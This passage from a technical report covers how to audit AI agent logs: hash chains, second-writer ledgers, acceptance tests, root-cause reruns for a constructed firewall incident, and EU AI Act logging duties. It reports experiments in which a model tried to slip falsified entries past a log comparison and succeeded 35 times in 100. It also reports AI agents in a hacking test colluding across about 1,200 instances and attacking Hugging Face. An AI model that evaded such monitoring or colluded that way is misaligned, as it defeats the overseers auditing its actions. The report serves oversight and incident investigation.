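|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones | Software that can only add entries didn't edit earlier ones | Whether an administrator lifted the restriction |
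| Hash chain | Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it | Nobody changed or removed an entry in the middle and left the rest alone | Whether somebody recomputed the chain or cut off its end |
| Signature | The writer signs entries with a private key | Somebody with the key signed exactly these entries | Whether the key holder replaced an entry and signed again |
| Outside checkpoint | The firm regularly gives the latest hash to another party | The entries up to that point haven't changed since | Changes before the checkpoint |

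A short chain for the constructed firm shows how these fit together. The hashes here have four characters, and real ones are much longer.

```
02:14  disabled 12 accounts     previous: 0000   hash: 8a1f
02:16  changed firewall rule    previous: 8a1f   hash: 3c77
03:00  started nightly backup   previous: 3c77   hash: e502
```

If somebody deletes the firewall line, the backup line refers to a hash that no longer belongs to any entry. They could hide this by recomputing the backup line and every line after it. But if an outside party received `e502` at 03:05, the recomputed chain won't match it.

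Nian and colleagues rank a record's integrity, from lowest to highest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. The scale is useful, but it leaves out who holds the signing key, which matters because a harness that signs its own log can also sign false entries.

Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness write a false record in 28 runs. In half the runs, the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. The chain worked correctly, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

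The audit also covered the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had an append-only log written by the framework itself. A language model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

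### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao proves that a log can't support a claim about all of an agent's actions if only the party under audit writes it. Suppose the payments firm claims that a person approved every firewall change the assistant caused in September, and only the harness recorded those changes. The argument then goes like this:

1. The harness's log contains two changes, and both had valid approvals.
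2. Perhaps those were the only changes, in which case the claim is true.
3. Perhaps the assistant also caused a third change that nobody approved, and the harness didn't log it. In that case the claim is false.
4. The log is the same either way, so an auditor who relies on it has to give the same verdict either way.
5. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third change, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. The auditor can safely say only "undecidable".

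A longer log doesn't help establish that every change was recorded, because a change could go unlogged whatever the log contains. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help either, because they protect only the entries the harness submitted.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any. Even with this assumption in its favor, the firm can't prove its claim. The proof also requires a method that never gives a wrong verdict, which is stricter than ordinary auditing. Financial auditors work with samples and accept some risk of error, an approach Zhao doesn't address. If the firm let an outsider inspect and test the harness, most people would reasonably trust its log more, but because of the inspection rather than anything in the log.

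Financial auditors check for missing transactions by starting from an independent source, such as a confirmation from a customer, and looking for the transaction in the company's books. For an agent, the equivalent source is a second writer, which is a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action. Its record supports a claim about all actions only if no action can bypass that system.

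### How well readers spot an altered record

Dai and colleagues tested whether people and AI models can notice when something is wrong with a log. They used records from five harnesses, each of which attempted fourteen programming tasks twice. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a public set of coding problems. Three models and a group of human volunteers read the records, then tried to identify the fault the agent had been working on and to tell whether anyone had altered the record.

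For the second question, the researchers used 115 records and an altered copy of each. The human figures are majority verdicts.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called clean originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

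The models were good at naming the fault, but the harness's record was only part of the reason. They also received the failing test's output and the final code change, and Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs when given only those two items. The same model had driven the agents in these runs, which might have given it an advantage.

Gemini detected the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged more records of every kind, including clean ones. The gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is 43 points, about the same as Claude's 44. Even Claude's low false-alarm rate would cause trouble in practice. If one record in a hundred were altered, Claude would wrongly flag about ten clean records for every altered one it caught, so only about one warning in eleven would be correct.

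Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged as doubtful 7 of 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged faithful records more often (11 of 14) than records with a missing reply (8 of 14).

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check of who had written each passage. Investigators should therefore be wary when a model's incident summary describes a finding as independently confirmed.

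### What a second writer found

The same researchers then kept a separate ledger outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed. Software compared the ledger with the harness's record, looking for items that appeared in only one of them.

The most convincing test used 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for the comparison before any of these records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

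It did report missing items in some of those clean records, but these were real gaps, the unsaved SWE-agent tool calls mentioned earlier. SWE-agent was running as released, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had the ledger. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared with a ledger, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. SWE-agent may be an unusually bad case, but a reader can't tell from a single record whether it is one of the 33.

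An earlier test covered all five harnesses and found 109 of 115 alterations. Its false-alarm rate depended on the list of exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately add. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records when the exceptions were named in advance, but only one after the researchers had seen the records and added more exceptions. A firm that sets up such a comparison should expect false alarms while it learns what its own harness adds.

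It was also fairly hard to get a false item past the comparison undetected. A model that knew the rules tried 100 times, and 35 attempts succeeded against the original rules. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised two false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness.

The position of the second writer affects which false records it can expose. In one experiment, the harness gave the model the same false test results that it put in its record, so the ledger of model traffic agreed with the record. The ledger of programs showed that the test had failed, which exposed the problem in all 11 runs where it occurred. The payments firm therefore has reason to use the firewall's own log as a second writer, rather than relying only on a copy of the assistant's conversations.

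Whoever runs the ledger could still falsify it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A firm may be able to do the same if its provider keeps such copies. But the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a controlled setting, and a busy company network would probably produce more discrepancies with innocent causes.

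### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarize a company's files. When it reads a file for a user, the audit log should name the file. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that sometimes it didn't. Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this happened when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. He found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log.

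Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17. Korman reports that Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known software flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically, and that it told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft hadn't informed customers or the public, and Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* confirmed the date and rating. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), published on August 22, describes a test using a request for a summary without a link, and this time the audit record listed the files.

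Microsoft's reason makes sense for a flaw that customers would otherwise have to patch, but less so for a log, because the fix improves new entries and leaves the old ones incomplete. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 would need to know that a file name missing from the log is only weak evidence that the file wasn't accessed.

The case also shows how easily a firm can lack a second writer. When Copilot reads a file, Microsoft's log doesn't include the ordinary entry for a user opening it. This is deliberate, and Korman thinks it is correct, since the user didn't open the file directly. But when Copilot's entry lacked the file name, the log had no ordinary entry to compare it with.

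### An acceptance test with known actions

A firm can find many gaps in its logs by performing known actions and checking whether they appear. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for late entries, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. The log lacked four kinds of event, including changes to an agent's authentication and to the settings that control its conversation logging.

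Microsoft fixed all four by October. Two of them failed again in November, and they still appeared only some of the time or not at all when Datadog published its report in March 2026. Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A firm that tested only in October would have concluded that the log was fine.

For the payments firm, a test could go like this:

1. List the actions to perform, with the fields and responsibility chain that each entry should contain. Prepare the list without looking at the log, or it will omit whatever the log omits.
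2. Include every route by which the assistant can act, as well as calls that should fail, retries and refused proposals.
3. Perform the actions and note when each one happened.
4. Wait until late entries have had time to arrive.
5. Match each action to its entry and count what is missing.

Nian and colleagues define metrics for the last step. In a constructed run of 200 known actions, the results might look like this:

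| Metric | Definition | Constructed result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with at least one recorded field, divided by all relevant actions | 188 of 200, or 94% |
| Record fidelity | Average share of required fields present, counting only recorded actions | 8.5 of 10 fields, or 85% |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a full responsibility chain, divided by all relevant actions | 141 of 200, or 70.5% |

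Coverage and fidelity have different denominators, which can mislead people. Fidelity excludes the 12 missing actions, so the log contains only about 80% (94% of 85%) of the fields an investigator would need for all 200 actions. A firm could raise its fidelity score by deleting its worst entries, so it should always report coverage alongside fidelity.

Coverage can also overstate how complete the record is, because a single field is enough for an action to count. An entry might show that Copilot answered somebody but not which file it read. If the firm had listed the whole interaction as one action, that action would count as covered, but if it had listed reading the file separately, the reading could count as missing. The list should therefore treat each consequential effect as a separate action.

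Nian and colleagues also define two measures that a firm can calculate from the same run. The first is the share of the firm's rules for which compliance can be determined from the record. The second is the share of phases, such as approvals and retries, that appear in the record.

### What to repair first

A total of 94% doesn't show where the problem is, so the firm should break the results down by route. In the constructed run, the breakdown is:

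| Route | Known actions | Recorded | Full responsibility chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account changes through the gateway | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Database queries through the gateway | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Firewall changes by the playbook | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Changes by scheduled scripts | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 188 | 141 |

All 12 missing actions came from scheduled scripts, where coverage is only 40%. The playbook recorded every firewall change but never copied the assistant's identifier, so none of those entries has a full chain.

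The scripts should be fixed before the playbook. An investigator who finds a firewall entry without a full chain can ask who ran the playbook, but has no reason to ask about a change that left no entry. This order holds even though one small change to the playbook would complete 40 chains and raise attribution from 70.5% to 90.5%, while recording the 12 missing script actions could raise it only to 76.5%. If the missing actions had been harmless lookups, it would be reasonable to fix the playbook first.

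After the scripts and the playbook, the firm should look at which fields are missing, not just how many. If every entry lacked the approver, fidelity could still be 90%, but the firm couldn't check any rule that requires approval. A field missing from every entry usually deserves attention before several that are missing occasionally.

Nian and colleagues do not say what scores are good enough. For firewall and account changes, the firm should probably require full coverage in the test, but it might tolerate a few gaps for routine lookups. Even if 200 randomly chosen actions all appeared in the record, the true rate of missing entries could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

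The firm should repeat the test after each update to the harness, the logging software or the model. In SWE-agent, for example, the gap appears when a model requests several tools in one reply, so switching to a model that does this more often could create gaps even if the logging hasn't changed.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

An acceptance test covers only actions that somebody thought to try. To check real activity, the firm has to compare the harness's log with a second writer's log regularly, perhaps every day.

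Suppose that on another night at the example firm, the harness and the account service each logged 40 account changes. Comparing the totals would reveal no problem, but an analyst who matched individual entries would find only 39 pairs, with one entry left over in each log.

| Entry left over | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| In the account service's log only | The harness failed to log a change, the agent used another route, or a person used the agent's account | The identifier of the program that connected, and the grant log |
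| In the harness's log only | The call failed before it took effect, the account service lost an entry, or the harness logged something that didn't happen | The gateway's record of the call, and any errors at that time |

Tracing entries from the account service's log to the harness's log tests whether the harness's log is complete, and tracing them in the other direction tests whether the actions it records occurred. Zhao takes this distinction from an international auditing standard, which treats completeness and occurrence separately.

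The comparison works best in this order:

1. Choose a period and a kind of action that both logs should cover. A proposal that Ruiz rejected never reaches the account service, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.
2. Match entries by their shared identifier, and use each entry only once. Otherwise one real change could account for two logged ones.
3. Compare the details of each pair, such as the account and the result. Two entries can share an identifier and still disagree about what happened.
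4. Look just before and after the chosen period for entries that are still unmatched, because the two clocks may differ slightly.
5. Investigate whatever remains, and record the explanation.

If one of the logs has a gap, the analyst should mark that period as unchecked rather than count its entries as violations.

The firm should also make sure the two logs are independent. If the same administrator can edit both, or the account service simply copies its entries from the harness, agreement between them means little. Dai and colleagues gave their ledger's writers permission only to add rows, and set up the network so that the harness could reach the model only through the software that logged the traffic. They could then be confident that the ledger hadn't missed any model calls.

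Zhao suggests that a second writer keep only the fields that the comparison requires, with limits on who can read them and for how long. For account changes, the identifier, the account, the time and the result would usually be enough. Comparing the record with the firewall's own log could also expose a missing entry for the block at 02:16. The firewall's log wouldn't show that the assistant's verdict caused the change, so the firm would still have to repair the playbook to get that information.

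## Finding the cause of an incident from the record

Once the payments firm knows which of its entries it can trust, it can investigate why the payments stopped. An investigator who starts with the most suspicious entry may never look past it. In the constructed incident, that entry is Ruiz's nine-second approval, which is not the main cause.

### The steps of an investigation

1. State the harmful effect: what stopped working, on which system, and from when until when. Take this from the affected system's own log.
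2. Trace the effect back through the chain, from the change to the decision that allowed it, then to the AI output behind that decision and the inputs to that output.
3. List the rival causes before testing any of them. With an agent, they are usually the model, its configuration, its context, its permissions, the approval, and a human error somewhere else.
4. Look for a field whose value would differ depending on which cause is right.
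5. Where no field separates two causes, rerun the agent's step with one thing changed.
6. Write down what the evidence leaves undecided.

A rerun tests whether changing one thing would have prevented the harm. If so, that thing contributed to it. Several things can pass this test, so an investigation may find one main cause and a couple of conditions that let it do damage.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an incident into factors in the system (such as its training data), the context (such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document) and the agent's cognition (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, they want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The cognitive category seems hard for a firm to use, because a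 misunderstanding could come from the model, its instructions or a misleading document. It's more practical to list things that somebody can change and then test by rerunning the agent.

### Tracing the payments back to one verdict

"Payments stopped at about quarter past two" is too vague for the constructed incident because it fits both changes. Suppose the payment service's log shows the first failed payment at 02:16:04, one second after the firewall change. Payments work again when an engineer removes the block at 02:58, but the file that tells the banks whom to pay doesn't go out until somebody re-enables `billing-export` at 03:25.

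The firm therefore has two harmful effects to explain. The block stopped the payments, and disabling the account stopped the exports, which would have failed even without the block.

Nian and colleagues note that when several components produce an outcome jointly, an auditor has to recover part of a graph instead of a single chain. Here the graph is small, and its branches meet at the assistant's verdict:

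```
payments fail
  <- firewall change, 02:16:03
  <- rule 12, with confidence 0.86
  <- verdict v-3391

exports fail
  <- billing-export disabled, 02:14:16
  <- Ruiz's approval of batch b-118
  <- verdict v-3391

verdict v-3391
  <- step 3: alert a-7714, net-ranges version 7, memory m-052
```

The last line records what the model received, but not which inputs affected its verdict. The wiki page `net-ranges` is the firm's asset inventory, which lists its networks and the accounts that use them. Version 7 describes the subnet as a retired test network and the twelve service accounts as leftovers from it. Activity on a network that nobody should be using looks a lot like an intrusion, so the page could explain the verdict, but so could several other things.

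| Possible cause | Where to look | What the firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model that answered | `examplemodel-2026-08-19`, in use for less than a week |
| Configuration | The configuration hash | The same hash as in the previous month |
| Context | The inputs to step 3 | An inventory that wrongly calls the subnet retired |
| Permission | The grant and the permission policy | Both actions were allowed, and rule 12 makes no exception for payment systems |
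| Approval | Its timing, the display, and the sources opened | Nine seconds, names behind a link, no source opened |
| Human error elsewhere | The inventory's edit history | The network team moved payment servers onto the subnet in July and didn't update the page |

The edit history shows that the page was outdated and that no attacker had planted the description. The grant shows that the assistant stayed within its permissions. The unchanged hash rules out a recent configuration change, but a months-old flaw in the system prompt could still have contributed.

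The model and the inventory are harder to separate as causes. The timing suggests the model, since the firm had switched versions that week and had used the wrong inventory since July without an incident. But the entries would look the same whether the new model was too quick to act or any model would have drawn the same conclusion from that page. A hasty investigation would probably rely on the timing alone and go back to the old version.

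### Rerunning the verdict with one thing changed

To separate them, the firm reruns step 3 from the inputs it saved that night, with the tools disconnected so that no rerun can disable a real account. Before starting, the investigators decide that a rerun counts as repeating the proposal only if it proposes the same twelve accounts and names the same subnet. They correct only the inventory's lines about the subnet and its accounts, because rewriting the whole page would change more than one thing.

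A model can answer differently each time, so the firm runs each version of the step 20 times. Both the incident and the results are hypothetical.

| Model | Inventory | Repeated the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| New | Outdated, as on the night | 19 of 20 |
| Previous | Outdated | 18 of 20 |
| New | Corrected | 1 of 20 |

The other results mean little without the unchanged reruns, which show how often the new model repeats the proposal under the original conditions. If it had done so in only two of 20 attempts, the verdict that night would have been a rare accident, and a single rerun with the corrected page would prove nothing.

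Replacing the model made almost no difference, but correcting the inventory cut the count from 19 to 1, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The outdated inventory was the main cause, and reverting to the previous model would very probably have led to the same proposal.

With only twenty reruns, the new model's true rate with a correct inventory could be as high as about 25% at the 95% confidence level, so correcting the page doesn't make the assistant safe to leave unsupervised. These results could also miss a difference of ten percentage points between the two models. Nobody ran the previous model with the corrected inventory. The firm doesn't need that test to explain the incident, but would want it before deciding which model to keep.

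Investigators can't rerun Ruiz's decision, because Ruiz now knows the outcome. They can only follow the graph and ask what would have happened without each decision. If Ruiz had refused the batch, `billing-export` would have stayed active and the exports would have gone out, but the playbook would still have blocked the subnet. If rule 12 had required a person's approval, the block would have waited for it. The wrong verdict therefore reached `billing-export` through the batch approval and the subnet through the unattended playbook.

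It is unclear whether a more careful approval would have stopped the batch. The source Ruiz didn't open was the outdated inventory, which would have seemed to confirm that the accounts were leftovers. The name `billing-export` might have raised a doubt, but the screen didn't show it.

### Why "AI involved" is not a cause

An "AI involved" label would be correct for both actions in the constructed incident, but also for thousands of actions that went well. It would be the same in all three sets of reruns, including the one where the problem nearly disappeared. Someone who recorded it as the cause wouldn't know whether to replace the model, correct the page or change rule 12.

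Comparing failure rates can make the label look more informative than it is. Suppose that over a year at the firm, 12 of the 2,000 changes applied automatically on the assistant's output failed (0.6%), compared with 20 of the 6,000 changes people made themselves (0.33%). Automatic changes would appear almost twice as likely to fail.

The difference vanishes once the firm separates critical systems from the rest.

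| Systems | Automatic changes that failed | Human changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Other | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) |
| All | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) | 20 of 6,000 (0.33%) |

Changes to critical systems fail five times as often as other changes, whether a person or the assistant makes them. Half of the assistant's changes were to critical systems, compared with a sixth of the human ones. If people had made the same mix of changes as the assistant, their failure rate would have been 0.6%, the same as the assistant's.

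The table shows only that the overall gap is no evidence against automation, not that automatic changes are as safe as human ones. Ten failures in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so there could easily be a real difference that these figures don't reveal. People may also keep the awkward changes for themselves, which would make their judgement look worse than it is.

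The firm also has to classify each system as it stood before the change. If people call a system critical only after it fails, critical systems will seem more dangerous than they are. If the firm takes the classification from the outdated inventory, it will count the failure at 02:16 against a retired test network, in the wrong row of the table.

### Finding the failing step automatically

The constructed incident has one short conversation, but real agent logs can run to more than a hundred steps and are slow to read. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the cause of each of 184 failures in logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The work took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. The resulting dataset, Who&When, has become the standard test for software that tries to find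 the causes of such failures.

Its definition of a cause resembles the test behind a rerun. An agent's mistake is a decisive error if the failed run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place and the later steps following from that action. When several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the cause. The experts judged this by reading, without running the systems again.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in 14.2%. Models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the exact step when they judged one step at a time.

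Results had improved considerably by October 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method that finds the step where the failure became visible and traces the information behind that step backward. It then follows errors forward to see which were corrected, and narrows the possible causes to at most four candidates. A model judges whether repairing each candidate would have made the run succeed. When the researchers left out the candidates produced by tracing, accuracy on one half of the benchmark fell from 32.76% to 1.72%.

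Newer models do about as well with a plain request, which is all that Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead improved a small model and its harness together. They also tested them on TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). TraceElephant includes everything the agents received as well as what they wrote.

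| Work | Failures tested | Best result, right agent | Best result, right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long logs from one hand-built system | 74.14% | 32.76% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short logs from automatically built systems | 66.67% | 50.00% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | 82.14% | 39.29% |
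| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | 66.67% | 52.38% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Su and colleagues | TraceElephant | 70.78% | 38.36% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test on about half of the logs, and in several rows the two figures come from different models. Chen and colleagues also gave their software the correct answer to the failed task, which an investigator often doesn't have. Even so, the best systems now usually name the right agent, but on long logs they still miss the exact step more often than they find it.

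Better records make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the log, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably from the agents' outputs alone. A firm that saves only its assistant's replies would have the same problem. Rerunning the system from suspected steps helped less, raising accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

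Some of the accuracy may also have little to do with reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared published methods with rules that ignore the log's content. On the long logs in Who&When, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time. The three methods in the original Who&When paper's main comparison reached at most 8.77% on those logs, and that paper's best result there, with a reasoning model, was 13.79%. Naagarajan and Streif also built test sets in which agents often gave up, and on one of these the same rule was right 96% of the time. The 2026 results in the table are well above what such rules achieve on Who&When, but a vendor's accuracy figure means little without this comparison.

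Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, the model Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 12% of the long Who&When logs but 72% of the failures in Who&When Pro. The newer Who&When Pro extends the benchmark to 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). To learn how well such software would work on its own incidents, a firm has to test it on some whose cause is already known.

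Many failures may not have one decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures of customer service agents and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped early, when it could still have reached the goal. The share varied from none to 87% across the agents and tasks they examined. In another benchmark, 81% of the failed runs had more than one marked error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failure has a single correct attribution. It reports that models do well when they answer several times and the scoring accepts the views of different experts.

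The cause of the constructed incident depends on the definition used. Under the one in Who&When, it is step 3, where the assistant reached its verdict. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if someone whose job was to catch the mistake failed to do so. If Ruiz counts as part of the system, their definition makes Ruiz's approval the cause for the twelve accounts, but the cause for the subnet is still step 3, because nobody was responsible for checking the block. The outdated inventory can't be the cause under either definition, because a wiki page isn't a step that an agent took.

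For now, this kind of software seems most useful for deciding where to start reading. In the 2025 tests on long logs, a model that read everything at once found the exact step less than 5% of the time but came within five steps in 43% of cases. That could save an investigator hours, if somebody then checks the inputs to those steps. The record is still worth reading, because in the tests by Dai and colleagues, models that saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17% of runs, far less often than when they also had the harness's record and the result of the failing test.

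### Many agents and late discovery

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August, and OpenAI published its own report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

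METR was more cautious about the agents' motives, concluding that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. This caution is appropriate because messages show who took part much more directly than they show why, and an agent's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced it. The payments firm's method would also be hard to apply here. Each agent's input may have depended on messages from many others, so rerunning one agent's step with one message changed might reveal little about the group's behavior.

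Connecting the attack with the agents also took time. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI determined only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The delay can be much longer. In a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the action took place on June 18, was discovered in August, and was reported to the government on September 10, twelve weeks after it took place. Investigators should record these three dates separately. If they treat the discovery date as the incident date, they will search the wrong weeks of the log and may examine a model or permission policy that wasn't yet in use at the time.

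Starting an investigation late also makes reruns harder. If the payments firm had noticed its failed exports only in December, the network team might have corrected `net-ranges` by then. An investigator who reran the verdict with the current page would get a sensible result from the assistant and could wrongly conclude that the inventory had never been the problem.

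## Keeping the record and deciding who answers for an action

Investigators who start work in December can use September's records only if the firm has kept them. European law sets a minimum time for keeping the records of some AI systems. Deciding who should answer for what the records show is harder, and depends on contracts, other laws and judgement.

### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

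The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its logging duties only to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
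- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets those people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the party's own control. If a vendor hosts the harness and keeps its logs, the deployer may have little to retain unless the contract entitles it to a copy. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

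Article 12 requires logs that help people notice risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, it doesn't list which events to log, and as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A provider could probably comply without recording an influence mode.

The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a street with a watchlist. The logs of such a system must include at least:

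- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum uses. This is the closest the Act comes to a final authority field, but two names in a log wouldn't show how carefully either person had checked the match.

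### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that providers need were late. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the start date for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and machinery, now start on August 2, 2028.

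Many agents will remain outside the high-risk class after those dates. Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk. The security assistant in the constructed incident probably falls outside the class too, even if the payments firm counts as critical infrastructure. The high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers safety components, and the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

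The 2026 regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so a system intended only for automation, convenience or user assistance doesn't. A firm whose agent can stop its payments may therefore have no duty under the Act to log what the agent did. Other laws or the firm's contracts may still require a log, and the firm has its own interest in knowing what the agent did.

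### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into requirements that engineers can implement. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for logging. Voting on its draft closed in February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage.

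*prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft from the European standards body CEN, builds on the international standard and ties it to the Act. It entered its public comment stage on May 28, 2026, and publication is forecast for May 30, 2027, about six months before the first deadline. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight, and the German standards body DIN (2026) is accepting comments on it until October 7.

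The logging draft may change, but parts of it are already relevant to what a firm should keep. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires its logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event, so a payment file that never goes out would qualify.

The standard defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which may confuse readers because most log protections establish only that nobody has altered the entries. A vendor that offers "integrity" under this standard should therefore have to explain how it knows that nothing is missing.

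The draft's idea of traceability is also narrower than an investigator might hope. It means an authority or provider can reconstruct enough to check that the system was the version on the market and ran within its intended purpose. An agent can pass that check even if it blocked the wrong subnet and nobody can identify who authorized the block.

### Six months of records

A firm whose agents take 50,000 actions a day would accumulate about 9.15 million records in six months (183 days).

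At 2 KB each, enough for the five fields with identifiers and hashes, those records take up 18.3 GB. At 400 KB each, with the full prompts, documents, tool results and replies, they take up 3.66 TB. The full records would still fit on one ordinary hard disk, although backups and search indexes would multiply the space needed. The difference would matter more with a logging service that charges by volume, because the firm would send it 20 GB a day instead of 100 MB.

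So storage alone is a weak reason not to keep the context. The better reason is that 3.66 TB of prompts and documents would be among the firm's most sensitive collections.

Platforms may keep logs for less time than the firm needs. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub keeps audit log entries for 180 days, slightly less than any six-month period. It keeps Git events, such as copying a repository or pushing code to it, for only seven days. Somebody who starts investigating a stolen repository eight days after the theft can't use that log to find out which account copied it.

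Farrag and Saber conclude that the record of who approved a change expires after 180 days. This may overstate the loss, because a pull request's page normally still shows its reviews. But an organization would use the audit log to search across all its repositories, so one that may need the log later has to export it before it expires.

### Private data and secrets in the record

A prompt can contain a customer's bank details, information about a colleague's medical leave, or a pasted password. An agent's tool results can contain the same things without anyone having typed them. The firm has several ways to limit the damage, and each hinders an investigator differently.

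| Method | What it protects | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
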